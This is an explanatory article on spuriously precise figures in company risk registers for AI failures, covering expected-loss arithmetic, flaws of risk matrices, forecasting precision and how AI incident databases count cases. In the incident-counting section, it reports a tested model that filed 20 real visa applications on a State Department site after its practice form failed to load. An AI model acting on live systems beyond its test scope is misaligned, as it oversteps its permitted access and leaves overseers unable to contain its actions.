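# Spurious precision in company risk registers for AI failures, and how to avoid it

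## Risk registers and the argument for safety spending

A risk register is a company's list of things that could go wrong, each with a likelihood, an impact, an owner and a response. Firms have long recorded fires, frauds and data breaches in these registers, and many now include AI incidents. An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system causes loss or harm, though people disagree about exactly which events count. For example, a chatbot might promise a customer a discount that the company then has to honour, or a hiring tool might reject applicants of one sex.

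Entries in a risk register often give an incident's probability and cost. Managers multiply the two and compare the result with the price of a safeguard, which is any measure that makes an incident less likely or less costly. For a new AI system, the evidence for these numbers may be only a few months of use and some reported cases at other firms. An entry has spurious precision if it gives a figure more exactly, or a range more narrowly, than its evidence allows. This matters most when managers use the figure to decide whether to pay for safety.

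### What a register holds and who uses it

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a fairly full template. It was written for cybersecurity, but its columns suit most other risks. Each row lists a risk's number, priority, category and description, its likelihood and impact, a rating that combines the two, the response and its cost, the risk's owner and its current status. The description should run from cause to effect, because an analyst can assess a hurricane whose storm surge floods the data centre, damages file servers and interrupts sales, but not a general worry about floods.

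The response column takes one of four values. A firm can accept the risk and only monitor it, transfer part of the loss to someone else (often an insurer), mitigate the risk with safeguards, or avoid it, by giving up the activity if necessary.

People close to a system usually draft its entries in the risk register, and a named risk owner is accountable for each one. Quinn and colleagues recommend a register for every high-value system and every organisation within the enterprise. Staff at higher levels merge these registers, convert them to a common scale and rank the results to give senior executives and the board a short profile of the largest risks. The executives and board compare a software failure with a lawsuit or a broken supply chain, and use the comparison to set budgets, to speed up or cancel projects, and to decide what to disclose to regulators and investors.

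The template keeps each row short on purpose. Assumptions and reasoning go into a separate document, the risk detail record, so a director can read a likelihood of 3.7% without seeing how anyone arrived at it.

### How AI failures came to be listed

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening part of its voluntary AI framework, advised firms to fold AI risks into their general risk management and treat them alongside cybersecurity and privacy risks. Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk*, a study of the banking sector, reports that most banks do this by adding AI risks to their existing categories instead of creating a new one. The ORX Reference Taxonomy, a list of risk types that many banks share, now includes an "AI/ML" flag. If a model misclassifies transactions in a regulatory report, the bank files the incident under its usual heading and attaches the flag so that staff can find it later.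 Some failures fit the existing headings badly. Deloitte names hallucination, in which a system produces plausible but false output, and prompt injection, in which someone feeds a system text crafted to make it misbehave.

None of the main standards requires a firm to put a number on any of this. The most general is ISO 31000, whose current version is *Risk management* (2018). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes it as guidance on good practice, and firms can't be certified against it. A firm may describe likelihood in words or numbers, and may base it on measurement or judgement. ISO warns that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, which is a problem when the consequences are severe, and suggests combining techniques in such cases.

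NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but does not set a level of risk that a firm may tolerate. NIST says AI risk is hard to measure because experts have not agreed on reliable metrics, results in a laboratory may differ from results in use, and a firm that buys a model may know little about how its developer assessed it. It adds that a firm's inability to measure an AI risk does not show that the risk is high or low. NIST is now revising the framework. The changes the White House requested in July 2025 include cutting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would not alter the advice on measurement.

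ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage AI, requires a risk assessment. It leaves the method to the firm, as Huwyler (2025) points out in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*.

The demand for figures on AI risks comes largely from the inclusion of those risks in enterprise risk registers. Quinn and colleagues prefer quantitative methods, though they accept that some contexts rule them out, and encourage organisations to express risk in money where feasible so that they can defend their priorities. In a draft that NIST released in October 2026, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, Witte (2026) treats registers of technology risk as input to the risk profile that executives read. In the accompanying notice, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), NIST counts "super intelligence"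 among the fields covered and says that firms should be able to state such risks in financial, mission and reputational terms comparable with their other risks. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to adopt the phrase as the US government's new name for AI.

Huwyler, a professor of compliance and risk management in Madrid, makes the fullest case for expressing AI risks in money. Engineers talk about adversarial perturbations (small changes to an input that mislead a model), while directors and lawyers want to know about liability, fines and reputation. Huwyler argues that without a common unit, nobody can say how large a reserve to hold, whether a safeguard is worth its cost or how much insurance to buy. Huwyler proposes sorting threats into nine domains, turning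 each relevant threat into a concrete scenario, and giving every scenario a range of frequencies and losses based on past data and expert judgement. A computer simulation then combines these ranges. Huwyler concedes at the outset that the frequencies are hard to find, because the standard databases of software vulnerabilities do not track how often models hallucinate or discriminate.

### Frequency, severity and expected loss

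Suppose that a company's chatbot causes five incidents in two years, and that they cost $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $90,000.

Frequency is how many times a year a given kind of incident happens to a given firm or system, which here is 2.5. Severity is the cost of one incident, and because the five costs differ so much, there is more than one way to summarise it. The mean is the total of $100,000 divided by five, or $20,000. The median is the middle value, $3,000. A percentile generalises the median. Four of the five incidents cost $4,000 or less, so $4,000 is the 80th percentile.

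Expected annual loss is frequency multiplied by mean severity. Here that is 2.5 × $20,000, or $50,000 a year, which matches the $100,000 the company lost over two years. Using the median instead would give $7,500 and leave out most of the loss. But the mean depends heavily on the one $90,000 incident, without which the same calculation would have given $5,000 a year.

Registers usually have a column for likelihood, meaning the probability that the incident happens at least once in the year, but this calculation needs a frequency. The difference hardly matters for rare events. If incidents arrive independently and at a steady rate, a frequency of 0.037 a year corresponds to a probability of 3.6%. At 2.5 incidents a year the probability is about 92%, and the reader can no longer tell how many incidents to expect. Quinn and colleagues call the product of loss and probability "exposure", but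 statisticians and insurers also use that word for the amount of activity over which they count incidents, such as conversations or transactions. The second meaning is more useful for AI systems, and "expected annual loss" is a clearer name for the product.

Percentiles apply to whole years as well as to single incidents. Quinn and colleagues describe an imaginary organisation with a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. Its 62nd percentile of annual loss is $5 million, because it would lose less than that in 62 years out of 100. A loss exceedance curve, which plots the chance of exceeding each possible loss, contains far more information than an expected annual loss, which is a single number.

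### A retailer's refund agent

The following example is invented. A retailer uses an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions, to handle 2 million customer conversations a year. The agent can issue refunds. The retailer's register has this entry for it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | AI agent issues improper refunds |
| Likelihood | 3.7% a year |
| Impact | $4.2 million |
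| Expected annual loss | $155,400 |
| Proposed safeguard | Staff check unusual refunds before payment; $120,000 a year |
| Effect of safeguard | Cuts likelihood by 60%; benefit $93,240 a year |
| Response | Accept the risk; refuse the safeguard |
| Owner | Head of customer service |

The arithmetic is correct. Multiplying $4.2 million by 0.037 gives an expected annual loss of $155,400. The safeguard would cut the likelihood by 60%, to 1.48%, which would reduce the expected loss by $93,240, to $62,160. Adding the safeguard's $120,000 cost brings the yearly total to $182,160, which is $26,760 more than the retailer expects to lose by doing nothing. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the likelihood without it were at least roughly 4.8%.

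Taken literally, the entry also implies that the retailer loses nothing to this incident in 96.3% of years and $4.2 million in the other 3.7%, or about one year in 27. The median and 95th percentile annual losses are therefore both zero, and the 99th percentile is $4.2 million. The $155,400 figure is a long-run average, and the retailer never loses that amount in any single year.

### Six premises behind the refusal

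The rule that the retailer applied fits on one line. Let *f* be the frequency of the incident, *s* its mean severity, *r* the share of the expected loss that the safeguard removes and *c* what the safeguard costs each year. The firm buys the safeguard if

*r* × *f* × *s* > *c*

and refuses it otherwise. For the refund agent the left side is 0.6 × 0.037 × $4.2 million, or $93,240, and the right side is $120,000. To get from there to a sound refusal, the retailer has to rely on six premises.

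1. The firm can define the incident and count it. "Improper refunds" has to pick out one kind of event, clearly enough that two people who went through the same year of conversations would arrive at the same number.

2. The firm can estimate the incident's frequency for this system. The 3.7% has to describe this agent, with its present model, instructions and customers, in the year that the budget covers.

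3. The firm can estimate the incident's severity. The $4.2 million has to be the mean cost of such an incident, with the refunds themselves and whatever follows from them, such as legal fees or lost customers.

4. The firm can add up losses over a year and across systems. The board reads $155,400 next to the figures for the retailer's other AI systems, and treats their sum as what AI failures cost the company in a typical year.

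5. The firm knows what the safeguard does. The retailer puts the whole effect on likelihood, with a cut of 60%, and leaves the cost of an incident unchanged. Huwyler models safeguards in the same general way, as reductions in frequency or in the size of the loss.

6. Expected loss is the right test for spending. If a safeguard costs more than the expected loss it prevents, the firm should not buy it. This is a rule for making choices, so no quantity of data about refunds could establish it. It is also narrower than the advice in the general standards. Quinn and colleagues have a firm ask first whether a risk lies within its tolerance, the level of remaining risk that it is ready to bear, and look for a cost-effective response if it does not. For ISO the justification for treating a risk goes beyond economics and takes in the firm's obligations, its voluntary commitments and the views of the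 people its decisions affect.

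## Spurious precision in figures and in scores

A figure is spuriously precise if it is more exact than its evidence allows, even if it turns out to be correct. The true yearly likelihood of the retailer's refund incident might be 3.7%, but an entry of 3.7% would still be spuriously precise if the retailer had no evidence to distinguish it from 2% or 8%.

Other faults can look like spurious precision. An estimate is inaccurate if it is far from the truth. A manager who writes "perhaps one chance in three" when the true likelihood is 5% has made a large error without claiming much precision. Estimates are biased if their errors tend to go in the same direction, as when a team's forecasts of incident costs are below the actual cost nine times out of ten. A forecaster is poorly calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen 30% of the time. A wide range can be justified by limited evidence,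 as when an analyst finds one incident in 27 years of comparable use and therefore puts the yearly likelihood between 0.1% and 19%.

A firm has to compare its estimates with events to detect inaccuracy, bias or poor calibration, but a reader can start looking for spurious precision as soon as they see a figure.

### Four tests of a figure

One way to test a figure's precision is to have a second team estimate the same quantity from the same definition and records, without seeing the first team's answer. If the retailer's second team estimates 11%, even the first digit of 3.7% depends on who made the estimate. Agreement is less informative, because both teams may have relied on the same source.

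Another is to vary the inputs within their plausible range and see whether the decision survives. Suppose the retailer's staff agree that the likelihood could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the cost of an incident from $1 million to $10 million, and the safeguard's cut in likelihood from 30% to 90%. Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others as the register has them, gives these results:

| Input varied | Plausible range | Yearly benefit of the safeguard |
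|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1% to 10% | $25,200 to $252,000 |
| Cost of an incident | $1 million to $10 million | $22,200 to $222,000 |
| Cut in likelihood | 30% to 90% | $46,620 to $139,860 |

The safeguard costs $120,000 a year, which lies inside all three ranges. Changing any one of the inputs could therefore reverse the decision, so the entry's estimated benefit of $93,240 doesn't justify either refusing the safeguard or buying it.

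A reader can also check the analysts' record. If they have given 20 ranges, each with a stated 90% chance of containing the true value, about 18 should have contained it. If only 11 did, the ranges were much too narrow, and the next one probably is too. Analysts with few AI estimates whose outcomes are known will usually have forecast project costs or call volumes, and those forecasts give some idea of whether their ranges are too narrow. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes a related check for single probabilities. It takes old forecasts with known outcomes and changes the probabilities by increasing amounts, starting small, until the accuracy score becomes significantly worse. Any digits finer than that amount did not measurably improve accuracy.

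The last test is to trace each digit to its evidence. The 3.7% might come from the one incident in 27 years of use, since 1 divided by 27 is 3.7037%, and the division can be carried to as many digits as anyone wants. But even if the other systems were just like this one, the standard 95% confidence range for one event in 27 trials runs from 0.1% to 19%. The expected annual loss of $155,400 has four significant digits, although the two numbers multiplied to get it have only two each.

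The entry has to show the range beside the number. Rounding 3.7% to 4% is not enough, because a reader will still take 4% to rule out 10%. Readers also cannot assume that people round when they are unsure. Clements (2021), in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, found little evidence that US forecasters of inflation and unemployment round more when they are more uncertain about the future.

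### Ranks that look like numbers

Firms that distrust percentages often use a risk matrix instead, a grid, usually five by five, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Staff rank each risk from 1 to 5 on both axes and multiply the two ranks to get a score between 1 and 25. The cells are usually green for acceptable risks, yellow for those to watch and red for those the firm must reduce. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes such scoring as typical for AI risks and based mainly on intuition and a reading of the context.

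The arithmetic behind a score of 12 is worse than the arithmetic behind $155,400, although the score looks more modest. The numbers 1 to 5 only put categories in order, like places in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners finished. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that such ordinal scales support only comparison. Multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as dollars or probabilities, on which "twice as much" has a meaning. Multiplying "unlikely" by "severe" seems natural only after the words have been replaced with 2 and 4.

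Multiplying likelihood by impact can put the same two AI risks in a different order depending on how the ranks are numbered. Suppose one risk has likelihood 2 and impact 3, and another has likelihood 1 and impact 5. Their scores are 6 and 5, so the first risk comes out worse. Krisper lists 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 as another way to number five ranks. With those numbers, the scores become 2 × 4 = 8 and 1 × 16 = 16, so the second risk comes out worse. Some firms number their ranks downwards, so that 1 is the worst and a low score means a high risk. The scores are then 4 × 3 = 12 and 5 × 1 = 5, and the second risk again comes out worse.

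Data on AI harms often come as ranks. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) note in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* that annotators disagree about severity and that numerical scores, where they exist, can be inconsistent across sources. Many incident repositories therefore use labels such as "minor", "moderate" and "severe", which can be ranked without assuming how far apart they are. An analyst who converts those labels to 1, 2 and 3 and then multiplies them is making an assumption about those distances.

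Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel reviewed 30 oil and gas engineering papers that recommended risk matrices and showed one in use. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises their findings. Five of the 30 papers numbered their ranks downwards and the rest upwards. Most coloured the cells inconsistently, so that some red cells held smaller risks than some yellow ones. The researchers also found that small shifts in the boundaries between categories could produce large changes in the ranking. They point out that an open-ended top category gives very different losses the same rank. If "catastrophic" means any loss above $20 million, a loss of just over $20 million ranks the same as one of $50 billion, about the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout.

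### What Cox proved

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, set the rank numbers aside and asked whether a grid can be coloured so that the colours agree with the risks. Cox assumed that likelihood and impact are real quantities, each measured from 0 to 1, and that risk is their product. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through the proof, with impact on the horizontal axis and likelihood on the vertical.

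Cox begins with a modest requirement, that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell. Points of equal risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because likelihood must fall as impact rises to keep their product the same. The cell borders are horizontal or vertical, so they cannot follow such a curve. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, the curve through the middle of that edge would pass into both cells. The green cell would then contain points just above the curve and the red cell would contain points just below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge, and the matrix needs a third colour to separate them.

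The bottom left cell, where likelihood and impact are both lowest, must be green. A curve of constant, very small risk passes through this cell and runs close to both axes, crossing every other cell in the bottom row and the left column. Each of those other cells contains risks below the curve, which are smaller than the risks above it in the green corner, so none of those cells can be red.

Cox adds two more demands. A small rise in both likelihood and impact should not take a risk straight from green to red, and cells that contain equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the two extremes. Together, the three demands force the whole left column and bottom row to be green, and keep red out of the second column and second row. This leaves only one possible three-colour scheme for a 3×3 matrix and only one for a 4×4. According to Krisper, a 5×5 matrix has two.

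This means that in a 5×5 matrix with equal likelihood bands, where the bottom row covers everything below 20%, a 15% chance of the worst impact on the scale must have the same colour as a 15% chance of a trivial one. Many firms would want to colour the disaster red, but if they do, some of their red risks will have a smaller expected loss than some of their green ones.

Cox estimates that the colours in a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. When likelihood falls as impact rises, a matrix can even be "worse than useless", because ranking risks by colour can be less accurate than tossing a coin. Take a 2×2 matrix that cuts both scales at 0.5, and suppose that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus impact. A risk with impact 0.1 and likelihood 0.65 lands in a medium cell, though its likelihood times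 its impact is only 0.065. A risk with 0.375 on both scales lands in the low cell, though its product is 0.141. Under this rule, every medium risk has a smaller product than every low one.

Julian Talbot, a practitioner who otherwise praises Cox's article, objects that it relies on poorly designed matrices and that hardly anyone uses a 2×2. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a larger matrix on real data for 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The infections' frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81. The matrix correctly separated low risks from medium ones, though "low" covered a thousandfold range. The researchers found a reversal only after generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that managers should keep using the matrix to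 inform their decisions but should not let it drive them.

### Two AI risks in the wrong order

The uneven bands that companies tend to use can easily produce reversals. In this invented matrix, the likelihood ranks are below 1% a year, 1–5%, 5–20%, 20–50% and above 50%. The impact ranks are below $10,000, $10,000–$100,000, $100,000–$1 million, $1 million–$10 million and above $10 million. Each incident happens at most once a year.

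| | Chatbot gives wrong delivery dates | Agent sends records to the wrong customers |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 60% (rank 5) | 4% (rank 2) |
| Impact | $120,000 (rank 3) | $9 million (rank 4) |
| Score | 15 | 8 |
| Expected annual loss | $72,000 | $360,000 |

The delivery dates score almost twice as high as the misdirected records, but their expected loss is only a fifth as large. A firm that works down the list by score will spend its money on the smaller risk first. The example also assumes the firm knows all four inputs exactly, which it hardly ever would. A score can also jump when an estimate barely changes. If the likelihood of misdirected records moved from 4.9% to 5.1%, the score would rise from 8 to 12.

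Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues that uses a US military standard. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour loses 52.5 pounds a week, and a leak of ten pounds once a week loses ten pounds. Yet the standard's matrix rates the first leak as medium and the second as high.

Software can make such scores look even more exact. One example is PromptFluent's *AI Risk Exposure Index*, an online questionnaire about 18 AI risks. Users set likelihood and impact on sliders that go up to 5, and rate their current controls as a percentage. Both sliders start at 3 and the controls at 0%, and the page shows an "inherent risk" of 9.0 for every item before the user enters anything. It also shows a "residual risk", which normally means the risk that remains after controls. This is 9.0 for a service outage, 10.8 for hallucination and 13.5 for leaks of personal data. These values equal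 9.0 multiplied by a weight that differs by category, such as 1.2 or 1.5. The decimals come from the weights, and in most cases the risk after controls is higher than the risk before them.

### Do matrices help people decide?

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that risk matrices improve risk-management decisions. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) later reported two randomised experiments that tested how well 2,699 members of the British public read matrices. Participants saw one or two flood risks, either in a matrix or in a short text, and answered 18 questions that required comparing risks. In the first experiment, people averaged 7.6 correct answers with a standard matrix and 7.2 with the text, a difference that could easily be chance.

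The labels on the axes mattered much more. Each category in these matrices stood for a likelihood or impact five times greater than the one before. In the second experiment, participants who saw the usual labels, 1 to 5, averaged 7.6 correct answers, and those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4. The usual labels hid the size of the steps even though the researchers had just explained it to participants in writing. Most participants had not used a matrix before, so experienced risk managers may do better.

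Colour may bias decisions about safeguards too. The Winton Centre's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet from the Cambridge research group that ran these experiments, reports that people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. A manager with the same preference might pay for a safeguard that moves a risk from red to yellow and refuse one that removes more expected loss but leaves the risk in red.

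People who use matrices mostly defend them on other grounds. Julian Talbot (2018) argues that they keep a workshop on track, bring some consistency to priorities and start discussions that can be more useful than the rating. Jensen, Bird and Nichols (2022), in *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, treat the colours as an aid to making decisions and to talking with decision-makers. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that practitioners in the audience made a similar case when Bratvold presented the oil and gas findings. Bratvold answered that firms using matrices "are having the wrong conversation".

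The defence is partly right. A grid can help a dozen people agree which five of 60 AI risks deserve a closer look, and it gives engineers and lawyers a few shared words. But neither use requires multiplying the ranks or justifies using the score to refuse a particular safeguard. A guest post published by Wolters Kluwer suggests that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping possible accidents and checking that the critical controls work.

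### The case against retreating to words

The best evidence against replacing percentages and scores with words such as "unlikely" comes from geopolitical forecasting. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by US intelligence. The 380 questions asked, for example, whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

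The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it does not. The researchers then rounded every forecast to the middle of a bin, to imitate coarser language. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge that", three to low, medium and high confidence, and seven to a scale of words such as "very unlikely". The table gives the average increase in error from rounding.

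| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Top 2% ("superforecasters") | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% |

A few questions inflate the top group's average losses, but its median losses were still 142%, 55% and 10%. Every group lost accuracy, and the best forecasters lost the most. Barbara Mellers, a co-author, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real", but that in this field words and coarse scales lose information.

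Words also mean different things to different readers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30%. Friedman and colleagues recount that the Chiefs wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and that Kennedy took this as favourable odds. Ten years earlier, Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, found that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" meant different things by it. Sutherland and colleagues report that readings of the phrase ranged from 80/20 to 20/80.

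Official definitions do not fully solve this. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) attaches a numerical range to each of its probability terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that readers' interpretations departed from those ranges even when readers could consult the definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning, and a risk register can do the same with a few extra characters.

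The forecasting results apply only partly to AI risks. Every question in the tournament had an outcome that a judge could record, and forecasters made their predictions on average 76 days before the question closed. An entry in a risk register may concern an event that happens once in decades, if at all, and may be worded so that people disagree about whether the event has happened.

The results are also mixed for small probabilities, the range that includes most serious AI incidents. Across all forecasters, rounding within the lowest of the seven bins (0% to 14%) increased the error by 3.4% on average but slightly reduced the median error. For the top 2% of forecasters, it was clearly harmful, with a median loss of 32%. Fine distinctions between small probabilities can therefore be informative, but mainly when skilled people make them.

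Coarse words are a problem here too, because they hide differences that affect the decision. If the retailer replaced 3.7% with "remote" and a reader took this to mean 7%, which is about the middle of the lowest bin, the safeguard's benefit would come out at $176,400, and the retailer should buy it.

This evidence does not support the decimal in 3.7%. Nearly three quarters of the tournament's forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, and Friedman and colleagues compared percentages with bins, not whole percentages with tenths of a percent. A firm can conclude from the study that a rough number is usually better than a word, but the range around that number still has to come from the firm's own evidence.

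### Why firms produce such figures

Murphy and Matthews point to anchoring as part of the explanation. People start from a first number, such as a colleague's guess or an early analysis, and adjust it too little when new information arrives. If last year's register had 3.7%, this year's will probably have a similar figure.

Murphy and Matthews note that a team building an AI system has reason to call its risks manageable, because a high rating may delay the launch or force the team to pay for more controls. The team's rating can therefore be biased as well as spuriously precise. Murphy and Matthews propose replacing guesses with 64 factors that someone can document, such as whether anyone has tested the system for bias or how often the data change. This would make a rating much easier to trace to its evidence. But their method still adds up scores for the factors, and Krisper's objection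 applies to adding ranks as much as to multiplying them.

Boards add to the pressure, often unintentionally, because the risk profile they read ranks entries from many registers on one scale. An entry of "0.1% to 19%" is hard to merge and rank, so someone along the way is likely to replace it with one number. Murphy and Matthews see more subjectivity entering when results pass from technical teams to executives. Presentation also makes people less likely to question the number. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis on the oil and gas findings, observes that matrices can "appear authoritative and intellectually rigorous".

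Mikes (2009), in *Risk management and calculative cultures*, drew on field research inside large banks and found that risk departments differed in how much they trusted their numbers. Some staff trusted their models' output enough to base business decisions on it. Others treated the same kinds of numbers as rough signals, relied more on experience and judgement, and told senior managers about concerns they had not been able to quantify.

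## Counting AI incidents

The retailer's refusal depended first on whether it could define and count "improper refunds". Firms with few records of their own often use public databases of AI incidents instead. Either way, someone has to decide what counts as an AI incident.

### Four hard cases

In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when a deepfake video call, in which AI imitates real people, tricked an employee in Hong Kong. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) includes the case in its account of a report by the insurer Allianz. The fraud didn't require any of Arup's own AI systems to fail, and the criminals' system worked as they intended.

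A day-long outage at the retailer's model supplier is the opposite case, because the refund agent stops answering customers rather than giving them wrong answers. Allianz handled a related claim, in which an outage hit the supply chain platform of a large retailer that used AI for forecasting, inventory and warehouse work. Distribution centres went back to paper and picked the wrong products. AI did not cause the outage, but Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI claims, thinks dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did.

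An employee might also paste confidential documents into a public chatbot and get a good answer. Whether this causes harm depends on what happens to the text later, which the firm may never find out. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a similar case from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. In Incident 1507, engineers allegedly processed Indian students' data with Google's Gemini.

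Suppose a security firm's AI agents break into a company's business systems through third-party software and expose some customers' contact details. The security firm and the company may disagree about how serious the incident was. It is also unclear whether a break-in by someone else's AI should be counted together with incidents such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy.

Three possible definitions give these results:

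| Case | The firm's own AI made an error that caused a loss | The behaviour or use of any AI system caused loss or harm | AI caused, enlarged or nearly caused a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake payment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outage at a model supplier | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Secrets pasted into a chatbot | No | Only if harm follows | Yes |
| Intrusion by AI agents | No | Yes | Yes |

A firm that suffered all four in one year would report no AI incidents under the narrowest definition, between two and four under the middle one, and four under the widest.

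Allianz deals with this by sorting losses into types. A direct loss comes from an AI system's own mistake, decision or output. An AI-related loss comes from a legal or management problem, such as investors suing a company for exaggerating its use of AI. Deepfake fraud is an AI-accelerated loss, and the retailer's outage was an AI-dependency loss. If a register keeps these labels, readers can include or exclude each type, which they can't do with a single total.

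### One event or thousands

Even people who agree on what to count can disagree about where one incident ends and the next begins. Atherton's list has one entry for Discord's moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, but two entries for scammers who used AI-generated pictures of missing dogs to get money from two Florida families.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that is even harder to count. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was testing one of its models on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Someone could count this as 20 incidents, as one, or as none if they count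 only events that caused harm.

The choice of unit doesn't affect expected annual loss as long as frequency and severity use the same one. Suppose a faulty update makes the refund agent overpay 3,000 customers by $40 each over a weekend. The retailer can record one incident costing $120,000 or 3,000 incidents costing $40 each, and the total is the same. But if one analyst counts refunds and another estimates the cost of a bad weekend, multiplying their figures gives $360 million. The same mistake is easy to make when the frequency comes from a public database and the severity from the firm's own accounts. The retailer's entry has a cost of $4.2 million, so its unit must be an episode, not a single refund, but its description gives no way to recognise when an episode ends.

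People also disagree about which company an incident belongs to. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched cases from the AI Incident Database to companies listed in the United States. A second person repeated the matching for 80 incidents without seeing the first answers, in a sample that deliberately included the hardest ones. The first and second matchers agreed on 82.5%. All 14 disagreements were among the 27 incidents that involved more than one possible listed company, so they agreed on less than half of those. Such incidents are a small part of the 307 that the researchers matched, but a firm that buys its model from one company and its customer-service software from another will have many of them.

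### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors group the reports about each event under a numbered incident. It covers near harms as well as harms, according to *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. An event can be included even if the AI didn't malfunction. Recent entries include cases of police officers using a licence-plate reader system to track women they knew.

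MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its cases from the AI Incident Database, classifies them by cause and domain, and gives each classification a confidence rating. It also rates severity in ten categories of harm. Giudici and colleagues explain that each category has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, which makes 30 ratings per incident. In the June 2026 export they used, 567 of 1,498 incidents were under malicious actors and 314 (21%) were under failures and limitations of AI systems. Most registers are mainly about these failures and limitations.

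The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a mostly automated monitor to give policymakers evidence about AI incidents and hazards (events that could have led to harm). Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* found that the monitor was adding about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, when the AI Incident Database had 1,140 incidents in total.

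Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built *RiskNet* from 683 million records, nearly all of them news articles. They used keywords to find the records about AI, then a language model to pick out about 777,000 that described AI risks. Of these, 264,776 reported a concrete event, with someone involved, an AI system and a time or place. Another program compared similar reports in pairs and grouped those that seemed to describe the same event, which left 54,386 clusters.

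| Database | How cases get in | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and editors' research | 1,597 incidents in July 2026 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Classifies cases from the AI Incident Database | 1,498 incidents in June 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Mostly automated collection | About 330 new reports a month in 2025 |
| RiskNet | Automated search and grouping of news | 54,386 clusters in 2026 |

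RiskNet has about 34 times as many cases as the AI Incident Database, but its total depends heavily on the rule for grouping reports. Zhang and colleagues add a report to a cluster only if it matches every report already there. They first tried a looser rule that grouped two reports if each matched a third, but it put more than 260,000 reports, nearly the whole collection, into one cluster. The strict rule splits some incidents into several clusters, and in a test on 351 known incidents it produced 476. If it splits incidents as often in the whole collection, RiskNet's 54,386 clusters represent about 40,000 incidents.

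The labels are also uncertain. The model that classified every cluster chose the correct risk level, out of four, in only 54% of test cases.

### Why a news count is not a frequency

To turn a number of incidents into a frequency, an analyst needs to know the exposure, or amount of use, behind them. The analyst also needs to know what share of incidents anyone reported, because

reported cases = exposure × frequency × share reported.

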